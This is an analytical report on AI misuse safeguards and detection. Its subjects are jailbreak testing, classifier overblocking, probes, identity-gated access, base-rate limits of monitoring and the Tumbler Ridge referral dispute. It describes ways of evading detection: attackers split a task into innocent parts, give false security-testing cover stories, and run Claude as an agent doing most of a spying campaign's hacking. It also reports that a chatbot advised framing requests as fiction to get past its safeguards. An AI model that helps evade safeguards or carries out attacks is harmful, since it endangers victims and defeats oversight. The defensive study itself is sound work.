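| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system reduces computing about 29-fold compared with the earlier design. The "40x" that Cunningham and colleagues advertise is relative to the compute-heavy system in the second row. The final system refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. That is far below the 0.38% from 2025, but only a little below the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their own version of the earlier design.

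The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but thin. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious flaws on average. If flaws appear at random, a system no better than the earlier one would still show one or none about 12% of the time. Paid testing can also miss universal jailbreaks. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage system in the third row, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

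### How long do safeguards hold?

Tests by a company's own staff and paid volunteers don't show how a well-equipped outsider would do. The AI Security Institute employs such outsiders, and the UK government summarised their results in December 2025. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested was still vulnerable.

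Safeguards have improved unevenly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* bases the 40-fold figure on two models released six months apart, and notes that strong protection covers only certain kinds of request. Davies reports that the older model's safeguards took 10 minutes to break and the newer model's took 7 hours. Breaking the safeguards on biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers have evidently put most of their effort into preventing the misuse they fear most, and the safeguards against fraud are much weaker than those against growing a virus.

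Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle for a lone beginner, but hardly one for a criminal group or an intelligence agency. Also, once someone has found and shared a jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocks it.

These tests predate Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. On this view, safeguards built in before release mostly give those monitoring the model after release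 more time to detect misuse.

### What blocking costs legitimate users

Fable 5's strict blocking also affected legitimate requests. Its classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the user got an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests. Fable 5's classifiers also covered a much wider range of requests. At first, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, whatever their purpose.

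Much of this overblocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Widening the band makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also means that a jailbreak that only just beats the classifiers tends to unlock something harmless. Anthropic made the band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. It knew that the wider band would frustrate users.

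An incident three days after the launch led Anthropic to block more. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and considered the researchers' work routine defence. But it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming work more often.

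Anthropic later reversed part of this. In August it cut blocked biology requests by about 85%, but still barred dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In September it promised some users about 60% fewer interventions in cybersecurity work. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, said that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

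The cuts suggest that many of the original blocks stopped legitimate work. They don't show how much protection Anthropic gave up, because the percentages measure interventions, not harm. Overblocking can also weaken safety if users move to a competitor with fewer safeguards, or if defenders leave flaws unrepaired because the model would not discuss them.

### Why dual use sets a ceiling

Better classifiers can reduce many of these errors, but not all of them. In an account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

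| Group | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data to an attacker's machine | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code to exploit a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
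| Benign | Debugging, installing repairs, analysing records of network activity | Allow, apart from errors |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic writes that the difference between a tester and an attacker is who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and a request might not state either.

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request, word for word, and 990 of them are defenders and 10 are attackers. A classifier that scores only the text must give all 1,000 the same score, so a developer relying on it can only block everyone or help everyone. More training data will not change this, because the text doesn't contain what distinguishes the two groups. Users can add an explanation, but an attacker can write a convincing one too.

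An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent parts. In the earlier example of the stolen company files, Fable 5's classifiers should block Tuesday's request for break-in code, but they might let Monday's scan and Wednesday's sorting through. The attacker could also divide Tuesday's job into smaller programming tasks that any honest customer might request, then combine the results. Even a very accurate classifier could let each task through, because each is harmless by itself.

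Splitting a task takes skill, so this weakness should help experts more than beginners. But that advantage is shrinking. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), anyone can now download agent software that automates much of the work of chaining an attack's steps together.

Records of real attackers also show how little single requests can reveal. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, scoring each for risk and counting the attack techniques used. The account holders behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100. Yet they had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk ones. They stood out because they had built a system in which an AI agent carried out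 the steps one after another. A classifier that judges requests separately is poorly suited to detecting such a system. Anthropic cites attacks spread over many requests as one reason for its 30-day retention rule.

### Access by identity

When a request could come from either a defender or an attacker, a developer can ask the sender to prove who they are. Anthropic therefore offers its most capable models in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released on 9 November 2026 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply for access and can show a beneficial purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

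The arrangement grew out of Project Glasswing, a programme that began giving selected defenders an earlier Mythos model in April 2026. In the June versions, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its Glasswing partners. For selected biologists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Each user would get only the dangerous abilities their work requires.

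Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as making ransomware, as soon as someone requests it. It directs riskier dual-use work to its Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join, so that defenders can carry on. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists several models on which approved teams can get stronger cybersecurity abilities, including Mythos 5.2 and the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Researchers in the life sciences have a separate programme. For everyone else, an older Opus model answers when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request.

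OpenAI appears to divide its products in a similar way. Anthropic's comparison of leading models includes two from OpenAI, the specialised GPT-6 Cyber and the general GPT-6 Astra. On a test of hacking scenarios, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two models faced different tasks, so the scores cannot be used to rank them.

Classifiers can withhold a great deal of a model's capability. When Anthropic tested the June version of Fable 5 on hacking tasks, the classifiers prevented the model from making any progress. The testers did not try to evade the safeguards, so the result shows what an ordinary user would get but doesn't measure what a determined attacker could obtain.

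Checking identity means judging the applicant instead of the request, and applicants can also deceive. Anthropic describes criminals who stole the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI services, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The stolen keys did not give access to Mythos, but a vetted customer's key could be stolen in the same way. A record of honest work does not guarantee honesty either. One attacker in the same investigation claimed to have received legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies, while also breaking into those companies and extorting them.

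Vetting also burdens defenders. A large security firm can easily document its business, but a volunteer maintaining widely used free software may find this much harder. If approval is slow or favours large organisations, the people with the fewest resources for defence get the weakest tools. A developer that relies on vetting therefore has a reason to admit more users, but each one adds an account that someone could steal or misuse.

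### Has anyone misused the restricted models?

Evidence from actual use seems to support these safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and work on weapons. The misuse involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or of Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities without permission.

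Anthropic partly credits the safeguards, and that may be right. Criminals have less reason to use Fable if its classifiers block harmful requests. But the observation is weak evidence for this, because several other explanations would also fit it.

The public could use Fable 5 for only a few days in June and then from 1 July, which is less than a quarter of the period the report covers. Attackers therefore had little time to adopt it, and investigators had little time to notice those who did. Mythos models were available for longer, but only to a small number of selected organisations, which would probably have rarely misused them even without technical safeguards. Many criminals may also not have needed a better model. One group in the report used the models it already had to get from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

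The report also covers only cases that Anthropic detected, and it presents the most notable of them, not a representative sample. A user who found a way past Fable 5's classifiers might have escaped the investigators too. Opus 4.8 answered the requests that those classifiers flagged, so some people who tried to misuse Fable may have been counted as Opus users.

A stronger test would compare misuse per user on Fable and Opus over the same months, with investigators looking equally hard at both. It would also need to follow the people Fable turned away, because a fraudster who switches to Opus has not been stopped. Until someone publishes such figures, the absence of known cases could mean either that the safeguards are excellent or that few attackers have yet tried to defeat them.

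### Holding a model back

If a developer doubts that its safeguards are good enough, it can keep a model from the general public. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model only to its Glasswing partners. It said then that it hoped to offer such abilities to all users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Two months later it judged that it had them, and released Fable 5. A developer can also slow down earlier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had revealed a delay in training.

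Withholding a model prevents misuse more effectively than any classifier, because people without access cannot jailbreak it. It is also the least selective safeguard, since it shuts out every legitimate user the developer has not vetted. It does nothing about models already available. Where no law requires a developer to withhold a model, the developer alone decides when its safeguards are good enough for release.

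Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He is the chief executive of a company that has made wider access to a model's abilities depend on stronger safeguards. Given his view and that decision, the company could not easily claim later that it could not have foreseen what weak safeguards would allow.

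## How early can misuse be detected?

Once a hosted model is in use, its developer can score individual requests, measure the model's internal activity, look for patterns across an account, assign human investigators and follow up on tips from outside. The later steps draw on more evidence, so they can be more reliable, but by then an attack may be well under way.

### From a single request to an investigation

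The simplest detector is a classifier that scores each request separately and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A second language model can do the scoring, but this could double the cost of running the service (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

Probes need far less computation, because they reuse internal activity that the model already produces. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with hacking, and Google drew on their findings for the probes it now runs in Gemini. In very long prompts, a basic probe missed 99% of the attack requests that the researchers had placed among harmless code, because it averages its scores over the whole prompt. Their preferred design missed 3%. It averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, so a short harmful passage still stands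 out.

The researchers also compared this probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Kind of request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for help with an attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that slowly turn malicious | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
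| Attacks disguised in a story | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Using the probe and the language model together gave the lowest overall error, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, about 8%, to the language model. Most false alarms still affect security staff, which the researchers accepted. In their overall measure of error, wrongly flagging an ordinary request counts 25 times as much as wrongly flagging a security question.

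A more recent probe covers long tasks carried out by AI agents. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on about a million chunks of conversation, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe keeps a running memory, so its score for each word also reflects earlier messages. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model. The probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in the main test, but only 0.56% of ordinary programming sessions.

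The researchers then replayed attacks that had already beaten the model's own defences. The share of all attempts that succeeded without raising an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most alerts came before the model began its answer. However, 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours still got through at least once, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

The 93.1% is also less impressive than it looks, because the test probably omits many of the ambiguous dual-use cases that cause most trouble in practice. A language model labelled the chunks by answering a series of policy questions, and Alfano and colleagues excluded from the scoring any chunk where it could not settle on an answer.

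Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreak in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Each variation looks like a clumsy question, and the attack is clear only when they are viewed together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a developer has to store and compare conversations to find such patterns, which can extend over several accounts.

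OpenAI acts on such patterns in stages. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If suspicious hacking activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access while it reviews the case, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. A deployer can give each of its customers a separate identifier, which lets OpenAI suspend a single customer after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one customer's behaviour.

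Human investigators work out what the activity was for. They can read a conversation alongside the account's history and decide, for example, that an alarming request came from a student doing an exercise. OpenAI considers how serious the activity was, what the law requires and whether the user has done it before when it chooses a penalty.

Tips can reveal misuse that doesn't show in the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, earning money for their government's weapons programmes. About 61% of their activity was ordinary work on the visible parts of websites, with nothing in the requests for a classifier to flag. Anthropic found many of the accounts through public reporting, and more through private exchanges with other investigators. However,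 tips often arrive after someone else has noticed the harm.

### The stages of an attack

Security teams commonly describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its two main levels are tactics, which are what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point, and techniques, which are ways of achieving it.

The version that Anthropic used in 2026 has 14 tactics, from reconnaissance, through building tools and getting into a network, to stealing data and causing damage. Lateral movement, one of the later tactics, means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. Attackers do not always follow the order, and many go back to exploring once they are inside the network.

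Detecting misuse is most valuable at the reconnaissance stage. In the earlier example of the stolen company files, the company had not yet lost anything on Monday and could still have replaced its old file-transfer program.

The time between misuse of an AI system and the attack it supports can be short. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an unidentified group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send deceptive emails to all those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector.

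### Attacker, tester or journalist?

Reconnaissance is also the hardest stage to judge. Three people could send an agent the same request, word for word, to list the servers that a company exposes to the internet and the names and job titles of its technical staff. One might be planning to break in, another might be a security tester the company has hired, and the third might be a journalist investigating how carelessly the company handles customers' data.

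Real cases are just as ambiguous. A North Korean group tracked by Google Threat Intelligence Group used Gemini to research defence and security companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries, so it could pose as a recruiter. A real recruiter would look up the same things. Alfano and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote the scenarios for their probe. They could treat work on repairs as always harmless and stealing passwords as always harmful, but whether scanning a network was harmful depended on its purpose. A detector therefore needs evidence about the target, the user's authorisation, the sequence of actions and the degree of automation.

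The target matters because a tester normally works on an employer's or a client's systems. In 2025 a criminal used Claude to scan thousands of the entry points that companies' staff use to connect from home, and sorted the results by country and technology. Anthropic linked this person to data theft and extortion that may have affected 17 organisations in a month. An ordinary client list would not explain such a search, but some researchers survey large parts of the internet for good reasons, and a large security firm may have clients in dozens of countries.

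Authorisation would settle many cases if the developer could verify it, but a statement typed into a prompt is very weak evidence. The extortionist claimed in a file of standing instructions that the work was security testing under official support contracts. A Chinese group told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a new tool, then had the model analyse test results against particular targets in the United States.

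Checks outside the conversation are more reliable. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must identify themselves or their organisation, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their own accounts. By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems must apply separately for that service, because knowing who the tester is does not show that the target has agreed. OpenAI leaves part of this job to its approved customers, telling them to check each sensitive action by an agent against the agreed scope of work before the agent carries it out.

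The sequence of actions reveals more about intent as the work goes on. A tester who scans a server and finds a flaw will usually write a report, whereas a thief will start copying customer records. The journalist may never try to get in. These later actions are strong evidence, but a developer that waits for them loses most of the benefit of monitoring reconnaissance.

Developers can detect automation from the speed and persistence of requests, because nobody types several requests a second for hours. But honest testers also automate their work. In the study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues, 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and these attackers were no riskier than those who used the ordinary chat window.

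The signals are much more useful in combination. An unverified account that rapidly scans thirty unrelated organisations deserves investigation before it has broken into anything, while a verified tester who scans one client at the same speed probably does not.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to attackers. A detector that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 95 attackers and about 50,000 honest users. If the developer then runs a second check that keeps 90% of the flagged attackers and only 1% of the flagged honest users, about 86 attackers and 500 honest users remain flagged.

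| | Attackers | Honest users | Chance that an account in this group is an attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.19% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 500 | 15% |

The last column is the number of attackers divided by the total number of accounts in that row. After the first step, the chance that a flagged account belongs to an attacker is 95 ÷ 50,095, or about 1 in 530. For even half of these first alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 105,000, instead of one in 200.

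The second check makes human review practical. If an investigator needs half an hour for each account, the first list would take about 25,000 hours, more than a year's work for a dozen people, and the second would take under 300. However, the second check misses nine or ten attackers in addition to the five that the detector missed.

This only works if the second check uses new evidence. If both checks use the same text and the first wrongly flags an honest penetration tester as an attacker, the second probably will too. The second check should therefore consider evidence such as the account's history, its targets and whether the developer has verified its owner.

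Error rates for sessions can also be misleading when a developer is judging accounts. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built flagged 0.56% of ordinary programming sessions, close to the 0.5% in the example. If the errors were independent, an honest user with 100 sessions would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors are not independent, because some people's work regularly looks suspicious and other people's never does. Still, a developer that treated one flagged session as enough to condemn an account would end up investigating many of its busiest customers.

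These numbers affect what a developer can be blamed for. A developer with 50,000 unread alerts knows far less about any one user than the workshop owner in the earlier case, who watched a customer copy other people's keys. An alert that is wrong 529 times out of 530 is not a good reason to ban anyone. Once the chance that an alert is right rises to about one in seven, looking more closely is reasonable, and ignoring the list would be hard to excuse. A developer is also responsible for how it designs the checks, so having too many alerts is no excuse if an affordable second check would have sorted them.

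For the same reason, the first response to an alert should be mild and easy to reverse. When OpenAI's systems mistook programmers or security professionals for attackers, the systems could send their requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. These users could regain the newer model by joining a programme for trusted customers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also described a plan to check individual requests in most cases instead of restricting whole accounts. For its later cyber models, OpenAI still restricts accounts or organisations, and users who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal.

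### Monitoring and privacy

In the example, investigators would read the conversations of about 500 honest people to find 86 attackers. Without the second check, they would read those of 50,000 honest people. Those conversations might include medical questions, unpublished research or a company's source code. Automated scoring affects every user, including the millions who never trigger an alert.

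A developer can limit this intrusion by restricting who can read the records and how long they are kept. Under the 30-day rule for its most capable models, Anthropic does not let its employees read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system has flagged it for potential harm. Each time they do, Anthropic records it in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

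The time limit on storage protects honest users, but it can also erase evidence of an attack's early stages. If an attacker scans a company in March and breaks in two months later, investigators may have records of only the break-in, unless the scan itself raised an alert. Longer storage would preserve the earlier records, but it would also keep more private material that a thief or a court could obtain.

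With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's alternative for business customers, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 organisations, many of them in industries where the law restricts who may see certain information.

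This arrangement suits a case where someone has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to stop the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It offers less protection if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because they may be the first to see the alert. Anthropic limits the programme to eligible organisations, so the choice of who may join is also a safeguard.

Monitoring can also drive users away. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards interrupted the firm's security professionals during routine work of no use to an attacker, and that the retention rule may deter users who care about privacy. Skilled attackers have a reason to leave too, because no developer monitors an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine. If careful attackers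 and privacy-conscious customers both go elsewhere, the developer will see a smaller and less representative share of misuse.

### A year of banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues gives the most detailed public picture of what a developer's monitoring catches. From the accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, the researchers chose 832 whose activity they knew well enough to match to the ATT&CK catalogue. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts, so the sample leaves out everyone who escaped detection. It also leaves out banned users whose activity was too brief or unclear to classify.

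Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. They added these factors instead of multiplying them as traditional formulas do, because multiplying makes the whole score zero if any factor is zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, which suits a system meant to flag misuse before there is a victim. The score measures how worrying an account is, not the probability that an attack will succeed.

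Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The researchers think attackers, including some with little skill, were increasingly using Claude inside networks they had already entered. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic designed the score, applied it and chose the accounts, so outsiders cannot check how much the result depends on those decisions.

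Most of the recorded activity was preparation or concealment:

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools for an attack | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

The 54 attackers who used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was as strong a sign of a dangerous account. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it gives lateral movement one of the heaviest weights. Lateral movement would also be a poor warning sign by itself, because relying on it would miss more than 93% of these known attackers and detect the rest only after a break-in.

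The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with risk (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was almost as weak a predictor, with a correlation of 0.28. AI models make it easy for attackers to use many techniques. The median attacker in the study used 16, a range that might have indicated a well-funded professional group five years earlier. The espionage campaign exposed in November 2025 was so dangerous because of how the attackers linked their techniques.

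The study shows that 69% of banned attackers built attack tools, but its main gap for early detection is that it does not compare them with honest users. Many penetration testers build such tools for a living. Without knowing what share of all the people who build them are attackers, nobody can calculate how many false alarms a detector for tool-building would raise.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's reporting on late 2025 focuses more on reconnaissance. It describes groups tied to the governments of China, Iran and North Korea using Gemini to profile people, find email addresses and prepare believable approaches to their targets. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) became less common during the year, while searching for accounts inside a network became more common.

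The two companies measured different things. Google presents selected cases without totals and concentrates on government-backed groups, whereas Anthropic counted techniques across all sorts of attackers. Google could also connect some activity on Gemini with attacks it saw elsewhere, which made innocent-looking research much easier to interpret. Google had not seen government-backed groups achieve any breakthrough capability with AI, but Anthropic had by then described an attack that AI carried out most of.

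### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account.

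The operators connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools and wrote software that divided each attack into small technical tasks. Different instances of Claude then scanned servers, tested passwords or extracted data. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests.

A person chose the targets. Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and reported back, and the person decided whether to go ahead. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to get from the first scan to a foothold in the network, while the person spent two to ten minutes. Claude later collected passwords, worked out what each one gave access to and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the use of the passwords and the final choice of what to take.

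Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, though people still made the main decisions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained, but by then the false story about security testing had hidden the campaign long enough for it to launch. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign extended, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the authorities and affected organisations. Closing the accounts did not necessarily end the intrusions, because the evidence suggested that the group had already handed its access to other teams, who could continue without Claude.

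Earlier detection seems possible in principle. The group ran reconnaissance against several organisations in unrelated industries at once, with little human guidance, so its choice of targets and use of automation were both suspicious before any break-in. But a security firm with many clients might produce a similar pattern, and Anthropic has not published figures on how many such firms an earlier alarm would have flagged. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks sooner.

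Such systems now have to recognise many more kinds of attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from Russian spies to small extortion crews. Investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a government or a single criminal is behind it.

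## When must a developer warn the police or a likely victim?

Closing an account stops a person from using one service, but it does not protect anyone that person still means to hurt. The developer may also have to warn the likely victim or make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police or another authority. When Anthropic contacted the authorities and the affected organisations after the 2025 espionage campaign, it already had records of actual break-ins. A developer that finds a conversation about violence has much weaker evidence, because the user may be planning an attack, writing a novel or describing thoughts that frighten them.

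In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of such a user without telling the police. Eight months later, she carried out one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. Plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits now argue that OpenAI had a legal duty to report her.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from the company's vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI banned the account the same month it was flagged, for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities". The company has said that it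 considered alerting the police but did not (The Associated Press, 2026).

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, by then 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. About two dozen other people were hurt. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. In the spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

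### What OpenAI confirms and what the lawsuits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco federal court in April 2026. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September, as Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported. British Columbia and the local school board followed on 21 September. No court has tested any of their claims. The two sides disagree on several points:

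| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers find? | No "credible and imminent planning" | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| What happened to the idea of a referral? | OpenAI considered it, but the case did not meet its threshold | The safety team recommended it and leaders overruled the team |
| Who was involved in the decision? | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs; the investigators and lawyers report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
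| Did public relations play a part? | No | Yes, executives put the company's image ahead of public safety |

Deidre Rushlow, a teacher who sued in September, makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which lawyers write when a client believes something but cannot yet prove it. The province bases its claim that leaders overruled the safety team on OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Kwon calls the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". His denial, as Bond quotes it, concerns who took part and why, and does not address whether any reviewer recommended a referral, which matters more for OpenAI's responsibility.

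Whether a manager is wrong to overrule a reviewer depends on the manager's reason. Someone has to settle disagreements, and the reviewer may be mistaken. The manager might think that the conversations were fantasy, or that a police visit would do a troubled teenager more harm than good. Fear of bad publicity would be no excuse, because it has nothing to do with how dangerous the user is.

The sides also disagree about how ChatGPT behaved. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer, and advised her to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fiction. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500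 times.

Those figures show that the safeguards often worked. They don't give a failure rate, which would also require the number of harmful requests that ChatGPT answered. A long run of refusals can even weigh against OpenAI when the question is whether it should have warned someone, because software could have counted the refusals and sent the account to a reviewer. But the model can refuse a request without any employee knowing about it.

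OpenAI adds that the shooter disliked its updates in autumn 2025, said she would use another AI model and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If she took her plans elsewhere, OpenAI could see little of them after that. But what it had learned in June would still have been useful to the police.

### The old threshold and the new one

In June 2025 OpenAI referred users to the police only if it found "credible and imminent planning". This standard kept referrals rare and would usually have given the police something definite to act on. But it could miss people who were planning an attack, because they have no need to tell a chatbot where or when it will happen.

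O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases.

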